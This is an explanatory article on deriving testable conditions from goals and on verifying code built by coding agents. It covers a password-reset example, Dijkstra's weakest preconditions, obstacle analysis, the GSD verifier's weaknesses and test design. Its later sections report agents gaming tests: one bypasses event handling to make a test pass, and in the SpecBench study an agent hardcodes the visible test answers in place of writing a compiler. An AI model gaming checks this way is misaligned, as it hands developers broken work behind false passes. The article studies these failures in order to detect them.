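Sometimes the only specification is an old program whose behavior the agent has to reproduce. *Rebuild Dossier* (Fawcett, 2026) describes a tool that records an existing web application's behavior and turns the recording into a specification and tests for a rebuild. On one page with an animated counter, the tool's text capture recorded the counter at "0", while a screenshot recorded it at "104+". The agent rebuilding the page wrote "104+" as permanent text, without the animation.

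In another application, a generated test typed into a page before it was ready and lost the input. The agent bypassed the framework's normal event handling to make the test pass. Both agents treated an accident of the recording as a requirement. Both cases come from the tool's own author, and two such cases can't show how often this happens. Fawcett has since withdrawn several other claims in the report, including that the tool reliably enforced its own rules.

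A rebuild could copy a real bug in the same way. If a typing mistake years ago made reset links last 30 days, the old code, its tests and its database might all use 30 days. Fawcett's tool therefore requires both agreement between sources and some sign that a person made the decision, such as a comment in the code. Otherwise, it puts the question to a person. Neither of the two main applications in the report contained any such comments, so this rule hasn't been tested on real conflicting evidence.

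### Which gaps an agent may settle

The same idea works for new features. An agent may fill a gap in the specification on its own if someone with the authority to decide has already written down the answer, or if every reasonable answer would serve the user equally well. It should record what it chose. It should ask a person about any other gap, ideally before writing code that depends on the answer.

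| Gap in the password reset | Who settles it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the database table for links | Agent | Any clear name will do |
| Layout of the email | Agent | The company has a written template |
| When the 30 minutes start | Person | The answer changes who gets locked out |
| Whether a new request cancels earlier links | Person | Security and convenience pull in different directions |
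| What to show when no account has that email address | Person | The wrong message reveals who has an account |

Suppose the person decides that the time limit runs from the request, because the site can't reliably detect when an email arrives, and that a new request cancels earlier links. The person also chooses to show the same message whether or not the account exists. Some mail scanners open links automatically, so opening a link shouldn't use it up. The rule for links then becomes: "A reset link can set a new password once, within 30 minutes of the request, unless the user has since requested another link."

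## Working backward from the goal to conditions that can be tested

The company now has a rule for its reset links, but a developer still has to check whether the finished build follows it. Going down the agent's task list is not enough, because the agent can create the database table, write the function that makes links and build the page for choosing a password without the product ever sending an email.

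A goal-backward check starts from the outcome. For example, the developer asks what must be true for a user to get back into their account. Each answer is a condition, a single testable statement that must be true if the feature works, and the developer then tests each one. The verifier in Get Shit Done, an open-source workflow for coding agents, starts with the same question, but the reasoning behind it comes from much older research on requirements and program correctness.

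### The program and the world around it

Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson set out part of this reasoning in *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering* (1997). They distinguish the machine, which a team builds, from the environment, which the University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a glossary based on their paper, defines as the part of the real world relevant to the project. Zave writes that for requirements the environment is not just the most important thing but "the only thing". A user who has forgotten a password, for example, wants to get back into an account and doesn't care what the database contains.

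Zave and Jackson use "specification" in a narrower sense than usual, for one of three kinds of statement:

- The requirement, R, is what should be true in the world. For example, a user who has forgotten a password gets back into their account.
- The specification, S, is what the program does where it meets the world. When someone submits a registered address, the site gives the mail service a message containing a link.
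- The knowledge, K, is how the world behaves whatever the program does. The mail service delivers the messages it receives.

The team then needs to show that

S, K ⊢ R

or "R follows from S and K together". This is a satisfaction argument, and it can fail even if the code does exactly what S requires, because something in K may be false.

Van Lamsweerde's *From Worlds to Machines* describes an automatic handbrake that should release when the driver wants to set off. The controller can't detect what the driver wants, so it releases the brake when the engine speeds up. The designers assume that the engine speeds up only when the driver presses the accelerator. But the air conditioning also makes the engine speed up, so on a hot day the brake can release when the driver wants to stay put, even though the controller has met its specification. The designers could exclude the effect of the air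 conditioning, or give the driver a button.

A false assumption may also have contributed to a serious incident at Warsaw airport, where an Airbus A320 landed in the rain. As van Lamsweerde describes it, the braking logic may have relied on the wheels turning whenever the plane moved along the runway. But a plane can slide on a film of water without its wheels turning.

Some statements in K are safe to rely on, such as that nobody can click a link in an email that never arrived. Others are expectations about people, such as users keeping their mailboxes private, or hypotheses about conditions, such as mail arriving within a few minutes. The team should write down these expectations and hypotheses, because a change in the mail service could break the reset even if nobody changes the code.

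### Working backward through a withdrawal

For a few lines of code, a programmer can calculate exactly what must be true before the code runs for it to produce a desired result. Dijkstra (1975) introduced the weakest precondition for this purpose in *Guarded commands, non-determinacy and formal derivation of programs*. For a program P and a desired result Q, wp(P, Q) is the weakest condition on the starting state that guarantees P will finish with Q true. It holds in every starting state from which P is guaranteed to succeed, so it is necessary as well as sufficient. Tony Hoare's earlier preconditions were sufficient to prevent a wrong result, but did not guarantee that the program would finish.

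The simplest rule covers assignment. The statement x := e gives the variable x the value of the expression e, and

wp(x := e, Q) = Q[e/x]

where Q[e/x] means Q with e written in place of every x. Suppose a bank's program handles a withdrawal with the statement balance := balance − amount, and the balance afterward must be at least zero. Substituting gives:

wp(balance := balance − amount, balance ≥ 0)
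= (balance − amount ≥ 0)
= (amount ≤ balance)

A customer with $100 can therefore withdraw $100 but not $101. A programmer might have guessed two other conditions for a positive withdrawal. "The balance is at least zero beforehand" is necessary but too weak, since it would allow the customer to withdraw $120. "The balance is at least twice the amount" is sufficient but too strong, since it would rule out a withdrawal of $60.

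For two statements in a row, the programmer starts with the last one:

wp(P1; P2, Q) = wp(P1, wp(P2, Q))

If the bank deducts a fee before the withdrawal, amount ≤ balance must still hold right after the fee is deducted. Replacing balance with balance − fee gives amount ≤ balance − fee, which must hold before the fee is deducted. A program that checked only amount ≤ balance at the start would let a customer with $100 pay a $2 fee, withdraw $100 and end up at −$2.

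Dijkstra also used these calculations to write programs. The weakest precondition becomes a guard, a test the program runs before a statement. Here the guard is "if amount ≤ balance". The programmer must also decide what happens when the guard is false. For instance, the bank might refuse the withdrawal and leave the balance unchanged.

The calculation can't make up for an incomplete goal. The goal here required only that the final balance be at least zero, so the resulting condition, amount ≤ balance, allows a withdrawal of −$50, which adds $50 to the account.

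### From one goal to six conditions

There is no such rule for a mail service or for a person who checks email once a day. For systems like these, KAOS, a method for developing requirements, breaks a goal into subgoals. *Handling Obstacles in Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering* (van Lamsweerde and Letier, 2000) says the subgoals must be jointly sufficient, so that achieving all of them achieves the goal. Asking how to achieve a goal produces subgoals, and asking why it matters can reveal a larger goal that nobody wrote down.

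In one example, an ambulance service must mobilize an ambulance within three minutes of a call, and the ambulance must be close enough to arrive within 11 minutes. This goal has three subgoals: someone files the incident, an available ambulance receives the assignment, and its crew mobilizes. The splitting stops when each subgoal can be assigned to a single person, device or program. Subgoals assigned to the new software are its requirements, and the rest are assumptions, which the software generally can't enforce.

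The goal of the password reset has two halves. A user who has forgotten their password should be able to get back in, and the reset should not help anyone else get in or find out who has an account. Working backward through the first half, the user gets in by logging in with a new password, which they must have set through a link, which must have reached them. The second half concerns people who find an old email and people who never see an email at all. Together the two halves give six conditions:

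| | Condition | Why the goal needs it |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | A request from a registered address produces a delivered email with a link | Without the link, the user can't start |
| C2 | The link opens a form that sets a new password | The user has to replace the forgotten password |
| C3 | The new password then logs in and the old one does not | The change must take effect, and anyone who knew the old password must lose it as a way in |
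| C4 | The link fails on second use | Someone who finds the email later can't reuse it |
| C5 | The link fails after 30 minutes | An unused link in an old email becomes harmless |
| C6 | An unregistered address gets the same visible response | An outsider can't use the form to find out who has an account |

In C4, "use" means setting a password, and the 30 minutes in C5 run from the request.

The argument from these conditions to the goal also relies on several assumptions:

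- The mail service delivers messages to the right mailbox within a few minutes.
- The registered address still belongs to the user, and nobody else reads its mail.
- The user opens the email before the link expires.
- The server clocks are correct.

The last one is easy to overlook. If a site runs on two servers and the second server's clock is 10 minutes slow, a link that the first server creates at 9:00 will work on the second until 9:40, even if the code on both servers is correct.

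C1 depends partly on the mail service, so a test that sends a message to a real mailbox checks both the software and the delivery assumption. If the test fails, the developer still has to find out which one was wrong.

### Necessary conditions and sufficient ones

Asking "what must be true for the goal to hold?" produces necessary conditions. If one of them fails, the goal fails, and the developer can reject the build at once. But accepting a build requires the reverse argument, that if all the conditions hold then the goal does too. In symbols, where C stands for any one of n conditions:

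Each condition is necessary: R ⇒ C
Together they are sufficient: K ∧ C1 ∧ C2 ∧ … ∧ Cn ⇒ R

A developer can establish the first line for every condition on the list without having established the second.

Suppose an agent builds a password reset that meets C1 to C5. A registered user gets a link, sets a password and logs in, and the link fails when it should. But when someone enters an unregistered address, the page shows "No account uses this address." A stranger could submit 10,000 addresses and learn which ones belong to customers. On a dating site or a clinic's website, that could do serious harm. All five conditions are necessary, but together they are not sufficient, so passing the build because it meets them would be a false pass.

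A condition that isn't necessary can make a working build fail. If the list required the email to come from the company's own mail server, a working build that used an outside mail company would fail. So each condition should be necessary, to avoid false failures, and the whole set should be sufficient, to avoid false passes.

One way to test whether a set of conditions is sufficient is to try to describe a build that meets all of them and still breaks the rule. The six conditions allow such a build, in which an unused link still works after the user has requested another. If the older link is less than 30 minutes old, C4 and C5 hold, but the build breaks the rule that a new request cancels earlier links. C5 therefore needs a second part requiring the link to fail once the user has requested another.

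### Looking for obstacles

Inventing bad builds depends on imagination. Obstacle analysis, which van Lamsweerde and Letier added to KAOS, makes the search more systematic. An obstacle is a situation that would defeat the goal and that could really happen, given what the team knows about the world. For a goal of the form "whenever A happens, B eventually follows", they find obstacles in three steps. Applied to the reset, the steps are:

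1. Negate the goal. "Whenever a user requests a reset, they eventually set a new password" becomes "at some point a user requests a reset and never sets a new password".
2. List what must happen for the user to set a password. The email must arrive, and the user must open the link while it is valid.
3. Negate each item on the list. The email may never arrive, or the user may open the link too late. Each of these is a candidate obstacle, and repeating steps 2 and 3 uncovers its causes.

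Van Lamsweerde and Letier compare this procedure to Dijkstra's calculus. In both, a person works backward from a result to what would cause it, but in this procedure the result is a failure.

They also offer checklists as a quicker alternative. The entries include messages that go missing, arrive at the wrong place or time, or become corrupted. Another entry, confusion between units, would have prompted someone to ask whether the link's lifetime of 30 meant minutes or seconds. For a confidentiality goal, the team looks for "indiscretion" obstacles, which are ways information could leak. This is how a developer who had stopped at C5 might find C6. The checklists are easier to use than the formal procedure but less accurate, and they don't guarantee a complete list of obstacles.

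Applied to the reset, this kind of search turns up several problems that a straightforward test of C1 to C6 could miss:

| Obstacle | Why a test could miss it | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The site numbers its links in order, so an outsider can guess one | A test of C2 uses the link from the email | Extend C2 so that nobody can predict a working link |
| Two clicks at the same moment both set a password | A test of C4 may wait for the first use to finish | Test C4 with simultaneous uses as well |
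| A thief who is already logged in stays logged in | C3 covers new logins only | Ask a person whether a reset should log everyone out |
| The site responds more slowly to registered addresses because it sends an email first | A test of C6 may compare only the text on the page | Extend C6 to cover response time |
| The email arrives 35 minutes after the request | Prompt delivery is an assumption | Offer a new link on the page for expired links |

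A team can respond to an obstacle by eliminating it, making it rarer or tolerating it. The team can't make someone else's mail server faster, so it tolerates the late email by giving the user another way to reach the goal. A tester can look for a pattern in a thousand links but can't prove that the next one is unpredictable, so someone should also read the code that generates them.

Ruling out one obstacle gives only another necessary condition, so a team can still fall into the trap from the five-condition build. Van Lamsweerde and Letier call a set of obstacles complete if the goal must hold when none of them occurs. Their example is the assumption from the Warsaw incident that the wheels turn whenever the plane moves on the runway. The wheels may not turn because they aren't out, because they are blocked or because the plane is aquaplaning. This list is complete only if the designers also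 know that nothing else can stop the wheels from turning. Completeness therefore depends on what the team knows, and a team that has never heard of mail scanners can leave them off a list that every member thinks is complete.

Van Lamsweerde and Letier tried the method on the computer system that dispatched London's ambulances, which had two major failures in October and November 1992. They reconstructed the system's goals, derived obstacles to them and compared these obstacles with what had happened. The obstacles covered the problems in both failures, as well as many others that could have occurred but didn't. One obstacle was that a crew might take a different ambulance from the one named in the order. Poor handling of this had caused many of the reported failures.

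The result is encouraging but not strong evidence. The researchers were testing their own method, and they reconstructed the goals from the inquiry report on the failures, so they already knew what had gone wrong. A better test would give the original plans to people who didn't know the outcome, then count the real problems they found and measure the time they spent on unimportant ones. The study also long predates coding agents, so it provides no evidence about how well an agent can find obstacles to its own work.

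Even so, the search addresses the real problem of missing requirements. Cailliau and van Lamsweerde, in *Integrating Exception Handling in Goal Models*, count these among the major causes of software failure and attribute many of them to poor anticipation of what could go wrong.

### When to stop refining

A condition is small enough when one check can give a clear yes or no. A developer could split C1 further, into smaller conditions that the site accepts the request, creates a link, writes the message and gives it to the mail service, and that the service delivers it. Checking these separately helps to locate a fault if C1 fails, but adds little to the verdict on C1 if the right email arrives with a link in it.

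The search for obstacles needs a different stopping point. Van Lamsweerde and Letier suggest stopping when the team has an adequate response and the remaining risk is acceptable given the cost of reducing it. In the ambulance study, they didn't investigate why the vehicle-tracking system might report a wrong location, because they could plan a response without knowing. Similarly, an email may go missing because of a full mailbox or a spam filter, but the company needn't list every cause if its response is to let the user contact support. Mail scanners were worth identifying because they required a different response, a change to what counts as using the link.

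How thorough the search is should also depend on what is at stake. Van Lamsweerde and Letier recommend an exhaustive search for safety and security goals and a lighter one for less important goals. A password reset is a way into every account on the site, so its security conditions deserve a longer search than its email layout.

### Wording a condition so that it can fail

A good condition describes something that a person or a test can observe, which rules out "The reset is secure." A tester can check "A used link shows an error and leaves the password unchanged" by reading the page and then trying to log in.

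The condition must also be able to fail, meaning the developer can describe a failing result before running the check. A vague condition has no clear failing result, and even a precise one can pass for the wrong reason. For example, a site that shows the same message to everyone and never sends email meets C6. It also meets C4 and C5, but only because there is no link that could work twice or after 30 minutes. A check of C4 should therefore first confirm that the link works once.

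Finally, the condition should make sense to someone who has never seen the code. *The meaning of requirements* (Jackson, 1997) defines a requirement as a condition on the environment, as distinct from the machine. "The function `sendResetEmail` returns success" is a condition on the machine. A stub that sends nothing can meet it, while a working build that uses a different function name fails it. Requiring that the email arrive in the user's mailbox avoids both errors.

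Testing C5 takes care. The developer needs two accounts that request links at the same time. They set a password through one account's link at 29 minutes, to show that the link works, and try the other account's link for the first time at 31 minutes, when it should fail. Trying the same link at both times wouldn't test expiry, because the first attempt uses up the link, so the second would fail even if links never expired. Requesting two links for one account doesn't work either, since the second request cancels the first link.

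## Checking that the parts exist, do real work and are connected

C1 is the condition that a request from a registered address produces a delivered email with a link. Testing it fully requires a running site and a mailbox. But if no code in the project sends email, C1 is false, and a developer can find that out by reading the code. Get Shit Done (GSD) automates this kind of reading.

GSD is a collection of instructions and small programs that guides Claude Code and similar agents through planning, building and checking software in phases. Its original repository lists the creator as someone publishing as TÂCHES. GSD's *Changelog* (2026) dates the first release to 14 December 2025 and the verifier, the agent that checks finished work, to 15 January 2026 (the entry says 2025, but the neighboring entries show that it means 2026). By 8 March, the repository had 26,072 stars, which GitHub users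 give to projects they like or want to follow, according to oosmetrics' *gsd-build/get-shit-done* (2026). That repository is now a read-only archive, and a group called Open GSD continues the project as *GSD Core*.

### The list of must-haves

GSD's *Verifier Agent* describes the procedure as it stood in March 2026. Once the building agents finish a phase, GSD starts a separate verifier agent and tells it not to trust the builders' summaries. The verifier asks what must be true for the goal to be achieved, what must exist for those things to be true, and what must be connected for the parts to function.

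The answers form a list of must-haves. For C1 and for C4, the condition that a link fails on second use, the list might contain:

| | C1 | C4 |
|---|---|---|
| True | A request from a registered address produces a delivered email with a link | The link fails on second use |
| Exists | `sendResetEmail.ts`, which sends the email | `markLinkUsed.ts`, which records that a link has set a password |
| Wired | The request page calls the server, which calls `sendResetEmail` | The code that sets the new password calls `markLinkUsed` |

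The verifier normally takes this list from the plan, which another agent wrote. If the plan has no list, the verifier uses the success criteria in the project's roadmap, and if the roadmap has none, it derives three to seven conditions from the goal. So if the planning agent writes a list but leaves C4 out, the verifier never checks C4, even if the roadmap includes it.

A companion agent reduces this risk by checking the plan in a similar way before anyone writes code. GSD gives the example of a plan that includes a login endpoint but leaves out password hashing, which scrambles passwords before storage. Every task in that plan could succeed and still leave the login insecure.

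### Three levels and four verdicts

The verifier checks each file on the list at three levels. It first confirms that the file exists. A script then compares the file with the plan and reports a problem if, for example, the file is too short or lacks expected text. Finally, the verifier searches the project for lines that import the file's code, which makes it available elsewhere, and for lines that use it.

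| Exists | Does real work | Connected | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Verified |
| Yes | Yes | No | Orphaned |
| Yes | No | Not checked | Stub |
| No | Not checked | Not checked | Missing |

Suppose the building agent wrote this for C1:

```
export async function sendResetEmail(address: string, link: string) {
  // Send the password reset email
  console.log("email sent", address);
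}
```

The file exists, so it passes the first level. But it doesn't contain the text required by the plan, `mailClient.send`, which is the call that gives a message to the mail service. The verdict is "stub", and C1 fails.

For C4, suppose `markLinkUsed.ts` contains a correct handler that records the use of a link in the database. The file passes the first two levels. But the agent that wrote the code for setting a new password didn't connect the handler, so the verifier finds no import of it anywhere in the project. The verifier marks it "orphaned" and C4 fails, although a reviewer who looked only at this file would have approved it.

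The verifier also checks the connections on the list separately. A page is wired to the server if it calls the server and uses the response. If it ignores the response, the connection is partial, and the user may see "Check your email" even when the server returned an error. If the page never calls the server, the connection is not wired. A common example is a form whose submit button only stops the browser from reloading the page. The verifier does similar checks between the server and the database, and between stored data and what the page displays.

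The verifier then scans the changed files for placeholders: notes such as "TODO" and "coming soon", functions that return nothing, and functions that only write to a log. It grades each match as a blocker, a warning or information.

### What goes to a person and what goes back to the planner

Some questions always go to a person, including how a page looks, whether a user can complete a task, and whether an outside service works. C1 depends on a mail service, so an otherwise working password reset should end with the status "human_needed", not "passed". According to its changelog, GSD has saved these outstanding tests in a file since version 1.26.0 and warns about them when a phase ends, but it doesn't block the next phase if nobody does them.

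If the verifier finds a fault, the status is "gaps_found" and it writes a list for the planning agent. The entry for C4 might read:

```
gaps:
  - truth: "The link fails on second use"
    status: failed
    reason: "Nothing calls markLinkUsed"
    artifacts:
      - path: "src/reset/markLinkUsed.ts"
        issue: "No other file imports it"
    missing:
      - "Call markLinkUsed when a link sets a password"
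```

This entry is more useful than "the reset is incomplete" because it identifies the broken condition and the missing connection. The planner turns the entry into new tasks, other agents carry them out, and the verifier runs again. The second run repeats the full check only for items that failed. Items that passed get a quick check that they still exist and look reasonable. If the repair to C4 accidentally removed the call to `sendResetEmail`, the quick check could miss the error.

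### Later versions and derivatives

GSD changed quickly after this. Version 1.28.0, released on 22 March, added a fourth level and a few checks that run code. A later, undated version of the GSD verifier changes several other rules:

| | Procedure described in March 2026 | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Starting assumption | The builders' summaries may be wrong | The goal was missed until the code proves otherwise |
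| Conditions | From the plan, if it lists any | All roadmap criteria, plus any the plan adds |
| Fourth level | None | Real data must reach the pages that display it |
| Running code | None | Two to four commands of under 10 seconds each, without starting a server or changing data |
| Empty values | On the list of suspicious patterns | A stub only if users see the value and no other code fills it |
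| Deviations from the plan | No procedure | A person can accept one, giving a name and a reason |
| Work due in a later phase | Counts as a gap | Listed separately and ignored in the status |

The rule about roadmap criteria keeps C4 from being forgotten, as long as C4 is in the roadmap. The rule about deviations creates a new risk, because GSD matches an accepted deviation to a condition if at least 80% of the words overlap. Suppose a person accepts a failure of "Reset link works once for app users". The condition "Reset link works once for web users" shares six of its seven words, or 86%, so GSD could accept a failure of that condition too.

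Other developers have adapted the method. *Goal Verifier* also uses four levels, and treats a function as real if it has more than five lines and calls other code. This rule would reject a correct one-line mail function but could pass a stub with several lines of logging. Another version of *Goal Verifier*, from claude-code-superkit, requires fresh output from a test, a build or a run before approving anything. One GSD variant adds a fourth question, what the tests must prove, and looks for disabled tests and expected values copied from the software under test.

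### A pass for a link that works twice

The March instructions tell the verifier to "Use grep/file checks, not running the app", and the later version repeats this despite its short commands. Grep finds lines that contain a given piece of text, so a pass shows only that the code has a plausible structure, not that the feature works.

Some of the searches don't even establish that much. As printed, the search for functions that only write to a log can't find any, because its first command puts a line number at the start of every line and its second keeps only lines that begin with `const`, `function` or `=>`. The search for uses of a function also counts the line that defines it. If the password code imports `markLinkUsed` but never calls it, the searches find the import and the definition, which is enough for GSD to classify the function as wired.

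The verifier is a language model and may notice these problems when it reads the files, but it may not follow its instructions. The README for GSD 2, a later rewrite as a standalone program, describes the original as "hoping the LLM would follow instructions".

Even a verifier that follows every instruction can give a false pass. Suppose the building agent responds to the gap list by connecting the handler for C4, but rewrites it in the process:

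```
export async function markLinkUsed(token: string) {
  const link = await db.resetLinks.findOne({ token });
  link.usedAt = new Date();
}
```

The second line loads the link from the database, and the third records the time of use in the copy in memory. The code never calls `link.save()`, which this database library requires to write the change to the database. The next time someone opens the link, the server loads a fresh copy with no time of use, so they can use the link to set another password.

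The file passes all three levels. It exists, it contains the expected text `usedAt`, and the password code imports and calls it. GSD's search for a database query also succeeds, because the pattern matches database reads as well as writes. The later version's fourth level doesn't apply, since this file displays nothing. The later version's short commands can't test C4 either, because they must not change data and the test has to set a password.

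A person who tried the link twice would find the fault at once. A fault that appeared only after a restart would be harder to find. If the server kept its list of used links in memory, the second attempt would fail, as it should, until a restart erased the list. Since version 1.22.3, GSD's separate step for testing with a person has included a test from a fresh start when a phase changes server or database files. That test would expose the fault only if the tester used a link, restarted the server and tried the same link again before it expired.

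### A failure for code that works

The placeholder scan can also reject good code. When someone requests a reset for an unregistered address, the function that looks up accounts should report that none exists, often with the line `return null`. GSD lists this line as a pattern that indicates an empty implementation. If the verifier grades it as a blocker, the planner gets a request to fix working code. An agent might then replace the empty value with the message "No account uses this address". That would break C6, which requires the same visible response for registered and unregistered addresses.

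The later version's rule on empty values should prevent this, because the user never sees the null. But the scan also searches for the word "placeholder", which is the HTML name for the gray hint inside an empty form field, so a reset page with the hint "Email address" matches. The GSD variant that added the question about tests grades this pattern as a blocker.

Releasebot's *GSD Release Notes* lists a similar bug, in which a GSD import checker treated text that only looked like imports as missing imports and blocked the work.

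### An unsupported number and a missing measurement

GSD's instructions also state that 80% of stubs are in the connections between parts, but they give no data for this figure and don't explain what it counts. By GSD's own definitions, a working file that nothing uses is orphaned, not a stub. It's plausible that agents often build parts without connecting them, but the 80% figure shouldn't influence where to look.

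Neither the instructions nor the changelog reports how often the verifier is right. Researchers could measure this fairly easily by running it on 100 working features and 100 with known faults, then counting the false passes and false failures. They should also ask the same model, without GSD's procedure, whether each feature works. The procedure may add less than it appears to, as happened with SpecGuard, which found slightly fewer conflicts using GPT-5.6 Sol than the model found when asked directly.

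### Following calls instead of names

A call graph is a more reliable way to find unconnected code. A tool parses the program, makes a node for each function, and draws an arrow from one function to another if the first may call the second. It then starts from the entry points, the functions that something outside the program can trigger, such as a page request or a scheduled job. If E is the set of entry points, the tool computes

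R₀ = E
Rₙ₊₁ = Rₙ ∪ {g : some f in Rₙ may call g}

until a step adds nothing new. Any function outside the final set is unreachable, or dead code.

Suppose the password page triggers `handleReset`, which calls `setPassword`, which calls `savePassword`. Another function, `finishReset`, calls `markLinkUsed`, but nothing calls `finishReset`. The set of reachable functions starts with `handleReset`, gains `setPassword` and then `savePassword`, and stops growing. The tool therefore reports `finishReset` and `markLinkUsed` as dead. GSD's text search would classify `markLinkUsed` as wired, because it finds an import and a call in `finishReset`.

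A developer can use the same graph to look for the stub in C1 by checking whether any path leads from the reset request to the mail library's send function. If the graph includes every possible call and has no such path, the request can't send an email through that library. The result doesn't depend on what the agent named its functions or how many lines it wrote.

A complete graph is hard to get. Many web frameworks select which function to run based on a file's name or text in a settings file, so the tool has no ordinary call to follow. If the tool misses one of these connections, it reports working code as dead, but treating every uncertain call as possible means that some dead code is counted as reachable. A path in the graph also shows only that a call is possible. The call to `markLinkUsed` might depend on a setting that is switched off in the live product.

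### Recording which lines run

Coverage tools record which lines run while the software is in use. A developer can turn one on, request a link, set a password with it, and then read the report. If no line of `markLinkUsed` ran, that function didn't mark the link as used, whether because nothing calls it or because a setting is off. This works even when the framework chooses which function to call, because the tool records the one that ran.

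The run should be an end-to-end test, which uses the product through the same interface as its users. A small test that calls `markLinkUsed` directly would mark every line of that function as covered even if the product never calls it. One run covers only one route through the code, so an uncovered line isn't necessarily a fault. For example, the code for an expired link shouldn't run when the link hasn't expired.

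Coverage wouldn't find the missing `link.save()`, because it only measures whether existing lines run, and every line of the faulty function does. To find the omission, the end-to-end test has to try the link a second time and check the result.

### Tracing each requirement to its evidence

Call graphs and coverage both start from the code, so neither can reveal that nobody built C6. Requirement traceability starts from the requirements. The team gives each one an identifier and records which code implements it, which test checks it, and what happened when the test last ran:

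| Condition | Code | Test | Last result |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | `sendResetEmail.ts` | `reset-email` | Passed |
| C4 | `markLinkUsed.ts` | `reset-single-use` | Could not run |
| C6 | None | None | None |

The empty row for C6 shows a gap that no search of the existing code would find. Tracing the links from code back to requirements is also useful, because code with no linked requirement may be a feature that nobody asked for.

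GSD has a basic version of this. It reports any of a phase's requirements that no plan lists as covered. But it marks a requirement as satisfied if the verifier finds evidence of an implementation, so an unsaved change to C4's link could still count.

Verdi, a tool for tracking specifications, sets a higher standard by closing a feature only when every acceptance criterion has passed on evidence from continuous integration. It also reports a check that couldn't run instead of counting it as a pass, so C4 in the table would remain open.

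A table can be complete even if a test doesn't check its requirement. For example, if `reset-single-use` opens the link once, confirms that it works and stops, C4 will have code, a test and a passing result, even though the test never tried the link a second time.

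## Writing tests the agent cannot satisfy without meeting the specification

A passing test supports a condition only if the test would fail when the condition is false. Take C5, which requires a link to fail after 30 minutes. An agent might test it like this:

```
test("reset links expire", async () => {
  const link = await createLink("ana@example.com");
  expect(link.expiresAt).toBeDefined();
});
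```

This checks only that the link has an expiry time. It passes if that time is 30 seconds away, and it passes if no other code ever reads it. A stronger test moves a simulated clock and tries the links:

```
test("a link works at 29 minutes and fails at 31", async () => {
  const anasLink = await requestLink("ana@example.com");
  const bensLink = await requestLink("ben@example.com");
  clock.advanceMinutes(29);
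  expect(await setPassword(anasLink, "harbor-42")).toBe("accepted");
  clock.advanceMinutes(2);
  expect(await setPassword(bensLink, "meadow-17")).toBe("refused");
});
```

This test fails at 29 minutes if the code sets a 30-second limit, and at 31 minutes if the code stores an expiry time but never checks it. A last line could try to log Ben in with "meadow-17", in case the site shows an error but saves the password anyway.

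### Tests before code

A developer can write the stronger test before the agent starts, because the test depends only on the rule for links and the names of two operations. *SWE-Skills-Bench* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to do this with a language model. The model lists the behaviors that each acceptance criterion implies, picks ordinary and edge cases for each behavior, and writes tests that run the code and check its output instead of searching the code for keywords.

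It helps to run the new tests on a stub that refuses every link. The stronger test of C5 correctly fails on this stub at 29 minutes.

The agent also needs to know the names `requestLink` and `setPassword`. If they appear only in the tests, a correct implementation that uses other names will fail them, as happened to some correct solutions in SWE-bench Verified.

### What the builder's own tests miss

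An agent that misunderstands when the 30 minutes start will probably make the same mistake in its tests. *TDD-Agent* (2026) describes an agent that writes tests and code together and revises both. In most of its failures, the code passed the agent's own tests but failed the project's tests, which the agent couldn't see.

An agent can also understand the specification perfectly and still test only part of it. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) found this in an experiment with three small services, each with ten requirements. Claude Sonnet 5.5 built each service five times and wrote its own tests. The same model, in a fresh context, then wrote separate tests from the specification and added more after reading the code. The researchers ran both sets of tests on versions of the services with 46 planted faults.

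The builder's tests caught 85.1% of the faults on average, and the separate tests caught 95.4%. One fault tied the identifier that stops a retried payment from going through twice to a single login session instead of to the user. The builder's own code handled this correctly, but the builder never wrote a test for it, so its tests passed the faulty version.

All 15 programs were correct, so the experiment provides evidence of incomplete testing but not of shared misreadings. The fresh context made no difference to the testing of one of the three services. When the model worked from the specification alone, it also often noticed gaps that the researchers had left on purpose, such as whether an empty payment identifier was valid, a question the builder never raised.

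Having a different company's model write the tests did not help. GPT-5.5's tests caught 85.1% of the faults, the same share as the builder's own tests, though comparing a single pair of models can't separate the effect of independence from that of ability. Different authors can also make the same mistakes. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), programs that different agents wrote in different languages sometimes failed on exactly the same inputs.

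The number of tests an agent writes is a poor guide to how much it has checked. Chen and Peng (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, studied 5,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified problems by six models. The agents' test files contained many more statements that print a value than that check one, and printing a value can't make a test fail. GPT-5.2 rarely wrote test files but solved almost as many problems as the best model.

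### SpecBench: passing the visible tests

An agent given someone else's tests can aim to pass them instead of meeting the specification. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures this on 30 systems-level tasks. The smallest is a JSON parser, with a reference solution of about 1,500 lines, and the largest is an operating system kernel of about 110,000 lines.

The agent receives a specification, starter code made of stubs, and an average of 59 visible tests, which check features one at a time. When it finishes, the researchers run an average of 93 held-out tests, which the agent never sees. Most of these combine features. In the database task, for example, the visible tests cover joining tables, grouping rows and filtering the groups separately, while a held-out test might need all three in one query. The specification states that people will use the features together, and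 the reference solution passes both sets of tests.

The measure is simple:

gap = visible pass rate − held-out pass rate

The researchers made about 2,000 runs using Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, and OpenCode with several other models. Almost all the models passed nearly all the visible tests, but their scores on the held-out tests differed widely. Models that did better on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, tended to have smaller gaps between their visible and held-out scores, but even the strongest model had a gap. Claude Code's average gap was between 43 and 48 points under each of three strategies for choosing which attempt to improve. Newer models may do better.

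Gaps could be much larger on longer tasks. The largest was 21 points on tasks with reference solutions under 10,000 lines and 100 points on those over 25,000. The 90th-percentile gap, which only a tenth of runs exceeded, grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in length. Length accounted for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21).

Zhao and colleagues inspected examples and sorted them into genuine solutions, missed edge cases, features that worked only in isolation, and deliberate exploitation of the tests. Exploitation was rare, but in the most extreme case, an agent that was asked to write a C compiler wrote a program that stored the answers to the visible tests and compiled nothing. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out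 ones, but the search strategy discarded it because its visible score was lower.

Features that failed in combination were much more common. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out tests. It handled joins and grouping in separate pieces of code, so the grouping code couldn't find columns that a join had added.

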